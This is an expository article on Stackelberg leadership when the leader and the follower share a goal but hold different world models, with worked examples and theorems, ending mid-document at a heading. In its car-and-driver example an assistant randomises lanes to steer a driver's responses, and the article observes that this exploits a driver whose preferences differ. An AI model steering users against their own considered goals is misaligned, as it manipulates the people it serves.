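# The value of leadership in Stackelberg games when the players' models of the world differ

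## Three values to compare: joint optimum, best commitment and naive play

In a Stackelberg game, one of two players, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and responds as well as it can. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market where one firm fixes its output before its rival does. Economists still use the model for this kind of competition, and security agencies have used it to plan how to deploy guards whom an attacker can watch.

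In most of these applications, the two players want different things but agree about how the world works. Less attention has gone to players who want the same thing but disagree about how the world works. For example, a navigation system and a driver both want to arrive quickly and safely, but the driver thinks the motorway is more dangerous than it is. The system moves first, and the driver then decides what to do. The value of moving first to such a pair depends on how far the leader can influence the follower's response and whether the leader realises that it needs to.

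### Leader, follower and commitment

A commitment is a binding choice of strategy which the follower knows before it acts. Both parts of that matter. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, shows why with a small game, in which the leader picks Up or Down, the follower picks Left or Right, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
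| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players move at the same time, the leader does better with Up whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so it plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader can bind itself to Down, the follower's best response is Right and the leader gets 2. Announcing Down without a binding commitment doesn't help, because the follower knows the leader would gain by switching to Up at the last moment.

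Down is a pure commitment because it fixes one action. The leader can do better with a randomised commitment, which fixes the probability of each action. Suppose the leader commits to Up with probability 49% and Down with probability 51%. Right is still the follower's best response (it gives the follower 0.51, against 0.49 for Left), and the leader now averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probabilities approach 50% each, the leader's payoff approaches 2.5.

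This only works if the follower sees the probabilities but not the draw. If the leader tossed its coin first and then committed to the result, the follower would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and the leader's average payoff would be between 1 and 2. Conitzer points out that randomising over pure commitments is weaker than committing to a mixture.

At exactly even odds the follower is indifferent between Left and Right, so the theory needs a rule for breaking ties. In a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium, which *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes as the standard solution concept, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. In a *weak* Stackelberg equilibrium, it breaks them against the leader. The rule often matters because a leader keeps shifting its probabilities in the direction it prefers until the follower is about to change its response,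 so the best commitment is often at a point of indifference. In Conitzer's game, the leader gets 2.5 if ties are broken in its favour. If they are broken against it, the leader can get as close to 2.5 as it likes but not reach it, and "the best commitment" then means the limit.

Sometimes the two rules give different answers even in the limit. For example, a follower may believe that two routes are equally safe whatever the leader does, while in the leader's model one is far safer. No small adjustment by the leader will break that tie, so the leader's payoff depends on which route the follower happens to take.

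### What a model is

A player's model is its set of beliefs about how actions lead to outcomes. In a one-shot game, these beliefs are just probabilities assigned to outcomes. For decisions that unfold over many steps, the usual framework is the Markov decision process. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines it by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (for each state and action, the chance of landing in each possible next state), a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, and a reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power *t*. A policy assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards.

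With two players, the next state depends on what both of them do. A player's model is then the transition probabilities it believes in.

Garrido-Merchán's smallest example is a slippery corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. The only reward is 1, for entering the last cell, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the middle cell, the value *V* of walking right satisfies *V* = 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × *V*, which gives 0.976. The same calculation for the first cell gives 0.857.

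A second walker in the corridor wants the same reward and discounts it at the same rate, but believes that a step succeeds only one time in five. Under that model, the middle cell is worth 0.714 and the far cell 0.459. Both walkers still go right, so the disagreement does not yet change what they do. But if each is offered a sure 0.6 to leave from the far cell, the first walks on and the second takes the exit, because 0.6 is more than the 0.459 the second expects from staying in the corridor.

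### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about goals

The two walkers disagree about how slippery the floor is, which is a question of fact. Players can also disagree about goals, as they do in Conitzer's game. The theory of best responses applies to both cases in the same way, because a follower acts on its own expected payoff, and either kind of disagreement can make that payoff differ from the leader's.

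In control theory, a team is a group of decision makers with one common goal, and the classical theory also assumes that they share one set of probabilities. Basar (1985), in *An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models*, studied teams whose members share the goal but assign different probabilities to events. Each member then has a different expected cost, so the team problem becomes a game in which their interests, as each calculates them, partly conflict. It also starts to matter who moves first, whereas with shared probabilities the same joint plan is optimal whether the members decide as equals or one of them dominates.

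A problem in communications has the same structure. *Quadratic Signaling with Prior Mismatch at an Encoder and Decoder* (Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) studies an encoder that sends a signal through a noisy channel to a decoder. Both want the decoder's reconstruction to be close to the original, but they hold different beliefs about what the source tends to produce. An encoder that realises its decoder holds a mistaken belief should design its signal for a decoder with that belief. *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game* (2019) models a transmitter and a receiver who may differ in their beliefs, their objectives or both.

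So the formal tools carry over from one kind of disagreement to the other, but the interpretation of the result does not. In particular, whether a leader helps the follower by shaping its response can depend on the kind of disagreement.

### Three values and two gaps

Let u₁(x, y) be the expected value, by the leader's model, when the leader plays x and the follower plays y. Let u₂(x, y) be the expected value of the same pair by the follower's model. The follower's best response to x, written B(x), is the y that makes u₂(x, y) largest. Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, set out the comparison, for players who share a reward function, between three quantities:

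- The **joint optimum** is the largest u₁(x, y) over all pairs, as if the leader could choose for both players.
- The **Stackelberg value** is the largest u₁(x, B(x)) over all commitments x. The leader chooses only its own part, and it takes into account that the follower will respond by a different model.
- The **naive value** is u₁(x̄, B(x̄)), where the naive policy x̄ is the leader's part of the joint optimum. The leader plays x̄ on the false assumption that the follower shares its model and will supply the other half.

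The three values always satisfy joint optimum ≥ Stackelberg value ≥ naive value. The joint optimum is at least as high as the Stackelberg value because a leader choosing for both players could pick any pair (x, B(x)) that it can bring about by commitment. The best commitment is worth at least as much as the naive policy x̄ because x̄ is one of the commitments open to the leader.

The proof assumes only that the same tie-breaking rule is used throughout. It holds even if the leader's model is wrong, because all three values are calculated with u₁, which uses that model. It doesn't show how large the differences between the values are. If the players share both a model and a goal, the three values are equal, because the follower's best response to x̄ completes the joint optimum. Ties don't change this, since both players are indifferent between the same choices.

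When the models differ, two gaps can appear. The loss to disagreement is the joint optimum minus the Stackelberg value. No choice of commitment recovers it, so the leader would have to change what the follower believes or can do. The gain from modelling the follower is the Stackelberg value minus the naive value. The leader gets this gain by learning the follower's model and planning around it.

### A car, a driver and three lanes

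A simplified highway problem, adapted from Dimitrakakis and colleagues with invented numbers, illustrates all of these quantities. A car picks one of three lanes. The driver knows the car's rule for picking but must accept or override the pick without seeing it. Overriding puts the car in the slow lane and subtracts 1.5 from the driver's payoff for the effort. An accident subtracts 200. The driver and the car's designers both want a fast trip without an accident, but the driver believes every accident probability is five times its true value.

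| Outcome | Benefit | True accident probability | True value | Probability the driver believes | Value by the driver's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast lane | 10 | 1% | 8 | 5% | 0 |
| Middle lane | 7 | 0.5% | 6 | 2.5% | 2 |
| Slow lane | 4 | 0.1% | 3.8 | 0.5% | 3 |
| Override (slow lane, less 1.5) | 2.5 | 0.1% | 2.3 | 0.5% | 1.5 |

Each value is the benefit minus 200 times the accident probability. The fast lane is actually worth 10 − 2 = 8, but the driver estimates its value as 10 − 10 = 0.

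The joint optimum is 8: the car takes the fast lane and the driver lets it.

But the driver will override a car that commits to the fast lane, because overriding is worth 1.5 to the driver and accepting the fast lane is worth 0. The trip then ends in the slow lane with a true value of 2.3, which is the naive value.

The best pure commitment is the middle lane. The driver prefers the slow lane (3 against 2), but could get it only by overriding, which takes effort and reduces the driver's value to 1.5. The driver therefore accepts the middle lane, and the pair gets 6. The driver would also accept a commitment to the slow lane, but its true value is only 3.8.

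In the driver's model, accepting the middle lane is worth 2 and overriding is worth 1.5. The car can use this slack by committing to the fast lane with probability *q* and the middle lane otherwise. The driver then values accepting at 2(1 − *q*), which is more than 1.5 as long as *q* is below 1/4. The true value is 8*q* + 6(1 − *q*) = 6 + 2*q*, so the car wants the highest *q* that the driver will accept. As *q* approaches 1/4 from below, the true value approaches 6.5, the Stackelberg value. If ties go the leader's way, the car can use exactly 1/4. Dimitrakakis and colleagues assume that ties go against the leader, so at exactly 1/4 the driver would override and the value would fall back to 2.3.

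Mixing the slow lane with the fast lane can also keep the driver from overriding, but the middle lane does so with less loss of true value. An even split between fast and slow leaves the driver on the verge of overriding and has a true value of only 5.9. Every mixture of all three lanes that leaves the driver at that same point has a true value between 5.9 and 6.5.

Steering means choosing a commitment for the response it will produce. It works here only because the driver can't see which lane the car has picked before deciding whether to override. If the driver saw the lane first, they would override every time the car picked the fast lane. The mixture with *q* = 1/4 would then yield about 5.1, and the car would do best to choose the middle lane, which yields 6.

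The loss to disagreement is 8 − 6.5 = 1.5, and the gain from modelling the driver is 6.5 − 2.3 = 4.2. In this example, a leader that models the driver accurately can recover most of what naive play loses.

The car could also adopt the driver's model and act on it. By that model the slow lane is best, so the driver accepts it, and the true value is 3.8. Naive play yields 2.3. A car with perfectly accurate accident figures but no model of its driver does worse than a car that makes the driver's own mistake, because both trips end up in the slow lane but the naive car's driver has to make the effort of overriding to get there. This result depends on the penalty for overriding being small. If it were greater than 3, the driver would accept the fast lane and naive play would reach the joint optimum of 8.

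We can use the same table to compare a disagreement about facts with a disagreement about goals. Suppose the driver has the accident rates right but minds an accident five times as much, at a cost of 1,000. The driver's column is still 0, 2, 3 and 1.5, and the best commitment by the car's reckoning is also unchanged. The overrides are the same too, so nobody could tell the two drivers apart by watching them override.

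But a steered trip has a different value for each driver. The driver who is mistaken about the accident rates gets 6.5 by a standard that driver shares, and convincing accident statistics would persuade that driver to accept the fast lane, closing the remaining gap. The driver who really does mind accidents that much gets about 1.5, correctly calculated, when a car that simply took the slow lane would have delivered 3. Statistics won't help there, because the driver already believes them. It seems fair to call the car an assistant to the first driver, but it is exploiting the second driver's reluctance to make an effort.

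### What the numbers take for granted

The figure of 6.5 assumes that the leader's model is right. If accidents really were as common as the driver fears, the steered trip would be worth 1.5 and the slow lane 3, so the car's skill would have made things worse. Kazıklı and colleagues give a reason why the leader's model may be the more accurate one in their setting. The encoder observes the source directly and can correct its beliefs from many samples, while the decoder sees only what the encoder reveals. Whether a given assistant has the same advantage over its user is an empirical question.

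It also assumes that the leader knows the follower's model. A driver who overestimates the accident rates by a factor of six would override the mixture and even the middle lane (1 against 1.3).

The follower also has to see the commitment, and the commitment has to bind. Suppose the car had the driver's model exactly right but could not bind itself. If there were any chance of the driver accepting, the car would gain by taking the fast lane every time. The driver would expect this and override, leaving the pair with 2.3, the same as under naive play, so in this game knowledge of the follower is worth nothing without commitment. Seeing the commitment is also hard when it is a probability. A driver can't infer "just under 1/4" from a single trip, which is perhaps why Dimitrakakis and colleagues present the follower's best response as the endpoint of a process of adaptation.

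Finally, the follower has to best-respond without error. Gan and colleagues warn that a slightly suboptimal response can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. The lane example shows this. When the car commits to the fast lane with probability 24.9%, the driver values accepting at 1.502 and overriding at 1.5. A driver who overrides by mistake loses 0.002 by their own estimate, but the true value of the trip drops by 4.2.

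## Theorems on leadership when both players share one model

In the lane example, the pair loses 1.5 because of the driver's mistaken accident figures, even when the car makes its best commitment. Knowing what commitment is worth when neither player is mistaken helps in judging how much of such a loss comes from the mistake. The classical theorems on leadership cover this case, in which both players hold the same model and any conflict between them comes from their goals.

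In Conitzer's two-by-two game, for example, the leader gets 1 if the players move at the same time, 2 if it commits to Down, and up to 2.5 if it commits to a mixed strategy.

A leader that chose for both players would pick Up and Right and get 3. No commitment achieves this, because Right is not the follower's best response to Up. A naive leader that commits to Up, expecting Right, gets only 1 because the follower plays Left. The loss to disagreement is 0.5 and the gain from modelling the follower is 1.5, even though both players have the facts right. Some of the leader's gain comes from the follower, who gets 1 when the players move simultaneously and only about 0.5 under the mixture.

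### Leadership compared with equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, possibly randomised, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The only Nash equilibrium in Conitzer's game is Up and Left. Nash equilibrium is the standard prediction for players who move simultaneously, so it is a natural baseline for judging what a leader gains.

A badly chosen commitment can leave the leader below that baseline. A leader who commits to Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors will lose to a sensible opponent, but committing to play each move with probability one third does not lower the leader's expected payoff. As Conitzer notes, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the best mixed commitment in any two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, gives the leader exactly its Nash payoff.

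In other two-player games, the best commitment gives the leader at least its Nash payoff and often more. Suppose the leader commits to its strategy from a Nash equilibrium. Every action the follower uses in that equilibrium is then a best response. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, it picks the best response that gives the leader the highest payoff. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over the actions the follower uses in equilibrium, so the leader does at least as well by committing.

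Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a stronger result that also covers correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player which action to take, and neither player gains by disobeying. The leader can get more from a correlated equilibrium than from any Nash equilibrium, but never more than the leader can get by commitment.

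Conitzer compares two optimisation problems to explain why a leader who can commit does at least as well as in its best correlated equilibrium. The first problem finds that equilibrium by maximising the leader's expected payoff over all distributions of recommended actions that both players would obey. The second drops the constraints that give the leader a reason to obey, since a leader who can commit doesn't need one, so the maximum can only rise or stay the same.

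The leader can reach this new maximum without the mediator. Each recommendation to the follower is paired with a mixture of leader actions, and the recommended action is a best response to that mixture. The leader's overall payoff is an average over the recommendations, so at least one recommendation gives the leader at least that average. The leader can commit to the mixture paired with that recommendation.

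Ties complicate the comparison. In the following game, Right is never better for the follower than Left, and the two are equally good only if the leader is certain to play Down:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 5, 1 |

The leader commits to Down and gets 5 if the follower would answer Down with Right, but commits to Up and gets 1 if the follower would answer Down with Left. If the follower randomises at the tie between Left and Right, the leader can get any payoff between 1 and 5. The leader cannot break the tie in its favour by adding a small chance of Up, because any chance of Up makes Left strictly better for the follower.

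When the players move simultaneously, the leader's Nash payoffs range from 5/6 to 5. The lowest comes from an equilibrium in which the leader plays Down and the follower plays Right with probability 1/6. Von Stengel and Zamir compare the leadership and Nash ranges by their endpoints, and each endpoint of the leadership range is at least as high as the corresponding Nash endpoint.

In most games the range is a single number. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, give a sufficient condition: no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than the number of actions it plays with positive probability. They also show that in such games, if an optimal commitment is pure, it forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's response. So if the leader's best commitment gives a higher payoff than every Nash equilibrium, it must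 be mixed. Committing to Down in Conitzer's game gives the leader more than the Nash payoff, but it isn't the best commitment.

*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) had already pointed out that the guarantee fails with three or more players. Suppose a smuggler takes one of two roads, two guards each choose a road to watch, and an arrest requires both guards. If all three choose at once, the smuggler is caught at most a quarter of the time in any equilibrium. But if the smuggler first commits to a probability for each road, both guards can go to the likelier one and catch the smuggler at least half the time.

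The guards could not do this in a simultaneous equilibrium, because the smuggler would switch to the other road. A single follower picks its best response to a commitment, but two followers still play a game between themselves, and they may settle on an outcome that the leader would have disrupted if it were free to change its strategy.

### How large the gain can be

Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, measures the gain from commitment as a ratio. The value of pure commitment is the leader's payoff from its best pure commitment divided by its payoff without commitment, and the value of mixed commitment is the same ratio for its best mixed commitment. In Conitzer's game these values are 2 and 2.5, so mixed commitment improves on pure commitment by a factor of 1.25. For a class of games, Letchford uses the largest ratio that its games reach or approach.

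The value of pure commitment has no upper limit, even in two-by-two games. Letchford keeps the follower's payoffs from Conitzer's game and changes the leader's to ε for Up and Left, 1 for Up and Right, 0 for Down and Left, and 1 − ε for Down and Right. With ε = 0.01, the leader gets 0.01 in simultaneous play and 0.99 by committing to Down. The value of pure commitment is the ratio of these payoffs, 99, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks toward 0.

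A mixed commitment can also earn the leader arbitrarily many times more than the best pure commitment. If the leader gets only 0.02 when the players choose Down and Right, its best pure commitment yields 0.02, but a nearly even mixture yields about 0.51.

Letchford finds the same lack of a limit in symmetric three-by-three games, in games where players take turns with full information, and in simple security games. In one security game, a defender covers one of two targets and an attacker picks one to attack. The attacker gets 1 for hitting an uncovered target and 0 otherwise. The defender gets the following:

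| Attacked target | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0.5 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the defender covers each target half the time, the attacker nearly always attacks the first, and the defender gets about 0.02. If the defender instead commits to covering the first target slightly more than half the time, the attacker attacks the second and the defender gets about 0.75. The defender's coverage barely changes, so nearly all of the gain comes from the attacker switching targets.

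The benefit of commitment is limited in one class, linear routing games. In these games, *n* players each send a unit of traffic through a network, and the cost of using a link rises in proportion to the number of players on it. Commitment can cut the leader's cost by at most a factor of *n*. If no one else used the network, the leader's cheapest path would cost *c*, and no commitment can bring its cost below that. Without commitment, the leader could still use that path, and its cost would be at most *nc* even if everyone else used the path too. Letchford shows that some networks reach this limit.

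These ratios describe extreme cases. *On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) supplements them with averages over randomly drawn games. The ratios also depend on where zero lies on the payoff scale. If we add 1 to all the leader's payoffs in the game with a ratio of 99, the ratio falls to 1.97, even though neither player has any reason to act differently. Adding a constant doesn't change the differences between payoffs, such as the loss to disagreement.

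A leader's gain need not come at the follower's expense. Leonardos and Melolidakis discuss the Traveler's Dilemma. In its usual version, two travellers each claim an amount between 2 and 100. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the traveller who claimed less gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2. If one traveller commits to 100, the other will claim 99, so the leader gets 97 and the follower gets 101.

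In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024) find both kinds of result in one family of games. Two players divide their budgets among several battlefields, and each player wins a share of a battlefield's value equal to that player's share of the resources there. In the example below, the leader values the two battlefields at 1 and 5, the follower values them at 1 and 0.5, and the follower has a budget of 1.

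| Leader's budget | Order of play | Leader's split | Follower's split | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Simultaneous | 0.025, 0.475 | 0.340, 0.660 | 2.161 | 1.223 |
| 0.5 | Leader commits | 0.136, 0.364 | 0.559, 0.441 | 2.458 | 1.079 |
| 2 | Simultaneous | 0.667, 1.333 | 0.833, 0.167 | 4.889 | 0.611 |
| 2 | Leader commits | 0.543, 1.457 | 0.847, 0.153 | 4.915 | 0.657 |

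The poorer leader gains 14% by moving resources to the battlefield it cares less about, which draws the follower away from the one the leader wants. The richer leader moves resources to the battlefield it cares more about and leaves the follower more of the other. Both players gain, but the richer leader gains only about half a percent. Liu and colleagues prove that commitment can multiply the leader's payoff by at most the ratio of the combined budgets to the leader's own, so a rich leader never gains much.

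They show that the ratio can grow without limit when the leader is poor. Suppose the leader has a budget of 0.001 against the follower's 1 and cares almost only about the second battlefield, while the follower values the first 10,000 times as highly as the second. In simultaneous play, both players put nearly all of their budgets into the second battlefield, and the leader wins about 0.1% of it. If the leader instead commits half its budget to the first battlefield, the follower moves nearly all of its budget there, and the leader's share of the second rises to about 5%.

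If the players value the battlefields in the same proportions, the leader gains nothing by committing. The game is then zero-sum after rescaling, so this agrees with the minimax theorem.

### One goal and one model

A game in which the players have the same goal is the opposite extreme from a zero-sum game. If the players also share a model, the joint optimum, the Stackelberg value and the naive value are all equal. The leader doesn't need to randomise, because the value of a mixture is an average of the values of pure choices.

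The joint optimum is a Nash equilibrium even without a leader, because neither player can improve on the highest value available. So leadership can only determine which equilibrium the players reach; it can't give them a higher value than the best equilibrium.

For example, two friends want to meet and must choose between the station and the harbour. Meeting at the station is worth 2 to each of them, meeting at the harbour is worth 1, and missing each other is worth 0. Both going to the station is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the harbour, because neither friend would gain by changing plans alone. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each goes to the station with probability 1/3 and expects a value of 2/3. A friend who can commit to the station secures 2, which equals the value of the best equilibrium, twice that of the harbour equilibrium and three times that of the mixed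 one.

Many games have no bad equilibrium to avoid. Suppose we draw the four payoffs of a two-by-two game with a shared goal independently from the same continuous distribution. A second pure equilibrium exists only if the second-highest payoff is diagonally opposite the highest, which happens a third of the time. In the other two thirds of cases, one player has an action that is better whatever the other does, and the pair reaches the joint optimum without a leader. If the payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1, the better pure equilibrium averages 0.8 and the worse one, where it exists, averages 0.6.

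With several followers, the leader's commitment might not secure the joint optimum, because the followers could still fail to coordinate with one another.

In the lane example, if the driver had the right accident figures, the car could commit to the fast lane and the pair would get 8, without randomising or needing a special model of the driver. The loss of 1.5, the 4.2 at stake in modelling the driver and the usefulness of mixing lanes all come from the difference in models.

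### Commitments that depend on the follower's action

In all these games the leader fixes its action, or the probabilities of its actions, in advance. If the leader can act after the follower, it can instead commit to a rule for how to respond, which makes it possible to reach the joint optimum even when the players' goals differ.

In Conitzer's game, the leader could commit to answering Left with Down, and Right with Up 99% of the time and Down 1% of the time. The follower then gets 0 from Left and 0.01 from Right, so it chooses Right. The leader averages 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 2 = 2.99, and it can get as close to 3 as it likes by answering Right with Down less often.

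Control theorists call such rules incentive strategies. Basar and Selbuz showed in 1979 that the leader in a multistage control problem can sometimes reach its team optimum, the outcome it would get if both players worked towards the leader's goal. Ho, Luh and Olsder later developed the idea into a control-theoretic account of incentives.

A threat works only if the leader can observe the follower's action, or infer it from its effects, before responding. The leader must also bind itself to its response rule, because carrying out the threat may hurt the leader too. In Conitzer's game, answering Left with Down gives the leader 0, when Up would give it 1.

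The leader also needs a strong enough threat against every other action the follower could take, meaning a response that leaves the follower no better off than at the joint optimum. Suppose the follower in Conitzer's game also had an action that paid it 0.5 whatever the leader did. To make Right equally attractive, the leader would have to answer Right with Down half the time, which would bring the leader's payoff back to 2.5.

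When actions are quantities, the leader can replace the threat with a gradual adjustment. Suppose the follower chooses a number *v*, the leader chooses *u*, and the follower's cost is (*v* − 1)² + *u*². If *u* did not depend on *v*, the follower would choose *v* = 1, but the leader wants *v* = 3 and *u* = 1. The leader can commit to the rule *u* = 7 − 2*v*. The follower's cost becomes (*v* − 1)² + (7 − 2*v*)², which is smallest at *v* = 3, where *u* = 1.

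This requires the follower's cost to be sensitive to small changes in *u* near the target. If the leader wanted *u* = 0 and *v* = 3, no linear rule would reach the target exactly, although a steep one would come close.

The leader also has to know the follower's payoffs as the follower calculates them. A rule designed for a follower with accurate beliefs may fail with one whose beliefs are wrong.

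### When the follower can't see the commitment clearly

Kyle Bagwell objected in 1995 that the advantage of moving first may vanish if the follower's view of the leader's action is even slightly unreliable. In Conitzer's game, suppose the leader picks Up or Down and the follower gets a report of the choice that is wrong 10% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader will play Down will treat any report of Up as an error and play Right regardless. The leader then gains by switching to Up, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader plays Down for certain, however rare the errors are. The only pure equilibrium is Up and Left, which gives the leader 1, the same as if the follower had seen nothing.

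Van Damme and Hurkens replied in 1997 that this conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. With 10% errors, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader plays Down 90% of the time. After a report of Down, the follower plays Right. After a report of Up, the follower thinks an error is as likely as a real Up, and it plays Right three-eighths of the time. The leader gets 1.875 from either action, so it is willing to randomise. As errors become rarer, this payoff approaches the 2 that the leader would get from a perfectly observed commitment to Down.

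This reply shows only that commitment can keep its value. The same game has a third equilibrium, in which the leader plays Down only 10% of the time and gets 1.125. Van Damme and Hurkens give a theory of equilibrium selection that favours the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome, so their case for leadership depends partly on that theory.

A similar problem arises when the follower must pay a small cost to see the leader's action. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including the textbook model of a leading firm that sets its output first, such a cost leaves the leader with the payoff it would get if the follower couldn't see its action. When demand is linear, this happens because the leader has a single best output for any given probability that the follower looks, so it doesn't randomise. The follower can predict that output and has no reason to pay to see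 it. The leader then has no reason to choose an output for its effect on the follower.

This result does not apply to Conitzer's game because the leader can be indifferent between its two actions. If looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.01, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays Down 99% of the time, the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays Right, and the leader gets 2.

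*The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value if players are boundedly rational, for example if they choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. This is plausible, since a follower has more reason to check the leader's action if the leader might have made a mistake. A separate problem arises when followers must infer a randomised commitment from a limited number of past actions, because they may misjudge the probabilities.

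Noise does less harm when the players share a goal and a model. If the follower is certain that the leader will go to the station and ignores any report to the contrary, the leader has no reason to go anywhere else. Meeting at the station, the joint optimum, therefore remains an equilibrium however unreliable the reports are. But the leader can no longer rule out the equilibrium in which both go to the harbour. A follower who is certain that the leader will go there would dismiss a report of the station as an error, so the leader would do best to go to the harbour too.

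## Theorems on a shared goal with different models

When two players share a goal and a model, commitment only helps them settle on the better equilibrium. If their models differ, they can work against each other even though they want the same thing. Suppose an engineer and an operator both want a pump to run, and each sets one switch up or down. The engineer believes the pump runs only if the switches match, and the operator believes it runs only if they differ. The operator therefore expects the pump to fail at every pair of settings the engineer expects to work, and vice versa.

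If the engineer is right and could set both switches, the pump would certainly run, so the joint optimum is 1. A naive engineer commits to one setting, the operator chooses the opposite one, and the pump never runs. The engineer's best commitment is to toss a fair coin and hide the result, which makes the pump run half the time. The loss to disagreement and the gain from modelling the follower are both 0.5. The players calculate as they would in a zero-sum game, although both want the pump to run.

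### The multi-view decision process

Dimitrakakis and colleagues extend this kind of disagreement to decisions made over many steps. In a multi-view decision process, both players see the current state and act at the same time. They receive the same reward, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the state, and share the discount factor γ. Each player has its own transition probabilities. Given the current state and both actions, the leader assigns probabilities to the next state according to μ₁, and the follower does so according to μ₂.

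For a leader's policy x and a follower's policy y, player i's expected value is

uᵢ(x, y) = Eᵢ[ρ(s₁) + γρ(s₂) + γ²ρ(s₃) + …],

where ρ(sₜ) is the reward in the state reached at step t and Eᵢ is the expectation under μᵢ. If the players watched the same sequence of states, they would agree exactly on what it was worth. They disagree only about which sequences are likely.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues assume that the leader's model is correct. If the leader commits to a policy that depends only on the current state, the follower faces an ordinary Markov decision process and can solve it by standard methods. The follower does not need to know the leader's model, or even that the two models differ.

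### Rewriting a conflict of goals as a conflict of beliefs

A stochastic game moves between states and has a separate reward function for each player. It is general-sum if the players' rewards can relate to each other in any way. Dimitrakakis and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that any two-player general-sum stochastic game can be turned into a multi-view decision process in polynomial time and space.

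The idea is easiest to see in a one-shot game. Rescale each player's payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and treat them as that player's beliefs about the probability of a success that both players want. Conitzer's game then becomes:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2/3, 1 |

The leader believes that Up and Right will certainly succeed, and the follower believes that they will certainly fail. The follower's best responses are the same as before, so the leader's best commitment is still a nearly even mixture. It is worth 5/6 to the leader, which is the earlier value of 2.5 divided by 3.

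One way to handle many steps is to add two permanent states, success with a reward of 1 at every step and failure with a reward of 0. If the original game has a discount factor of 0.9, the new game has a discount factor of 0.95 and a chance of about 5.3% of ending in one of these states at each step. Each player believes that, if the game ends, the probability of success is that player's rescaled payoff for the step. The players agree about everything else. Each policy pair then has the same value to each player as in the original game after rescaling, because the chance of ending makes up for the weaker discounting.

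So every loss and gain from the previous section can arise between players with a shared goal, including the gains from commitment that are unbounded as a ratio. The lemma also explains why a leader would need to randomise in a game with identical payoffs, since the players' expected payoffs differ even though they receive the same payoff for each sequence of states. The conversion also shows that the leader's planning problem is NP-hard, because finding optimal commitments in stochastic games is NP-hard.

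*Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper on the same problem, lists misaligned reward models among the reasons an assistant and a person may disagree about the world. But the equivalence between different models and different goals holds only while beliefs stay fixed. The engineer and the operator could end their conflict by running the pump once, whereas no test would end a conflict between players with different goals. The formal model omits this difference because μ₂ never changes, and Dimitrakakis and colleagues leave the case of followers who learn for later work.

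### Influence and the distance between policies

The paper's bounds use the L1 distance between probability distributions, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes and ranges from 0 to 2. If one person puts the probability of an accident at 1% and another puts it at 5%, the L1 distance between their forecasts is 0.08, because they differ by 0.04 on an accident and 0.04 on no accident.

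A player's influence in a given state is the largest L1 distance it can create between next-state distributions by changing its own action while the other player's action stays the same. The leader's actual influence is calculated with μ₁ and its perceived influence with μ₂, the follower's model, and the two can be very different. For example, a person standing next to a lift's disconnected door-close button has no actual influence over the doors, but passengers who think the button works will respond to that person.

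The policy distance between two policies for the same player is the largest value, over all states, of the L1 distance between their action probabilities multiplied by the player's influence in that state. It ranges from 0 to 4. Two policies that choose completely different actions are at distance 0 if the actions make no difference to what happens next. Like influence, the distance depends on whose model we use.

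Lemma 3 limits how much a change of policy can matter. Let d₁(x, x′) be the distance between two of the leader's policies under μ₁, and let K = γ/(1 − γ)². Then, for any fixed follower's policy y,

u₁(x, y) − u₁(x′, y) ≤ K · d₁(x, x′).

The same bound, called a Lipschitz condition, holds under the follower's model and for changes in the follower's policy. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is the maximum value of all future rewards after a single move to a worse state. The other appears because the change of policy can cause such a move at every step, and the γ because the first effect comes one step late.

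The paper's simulations use a discount factor of γ = 0.95, which gives K = 380. All possible values lie between 0 and 20, so the bound is useless for policies more than about 0.053 apart. The distance between policies can be as large as 4.

Some of this looseness is easy to remove. An L1 distance counts each shift of probability twice, once where probability is removed and once where it is added. Lemma 3 double-counts in this way for both actions and next states, so counting each shift once makes the bound four times smaller. At γ = 0.95, the smaller bound is still useless for distances above about 0.21.

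### How much naive play can lose

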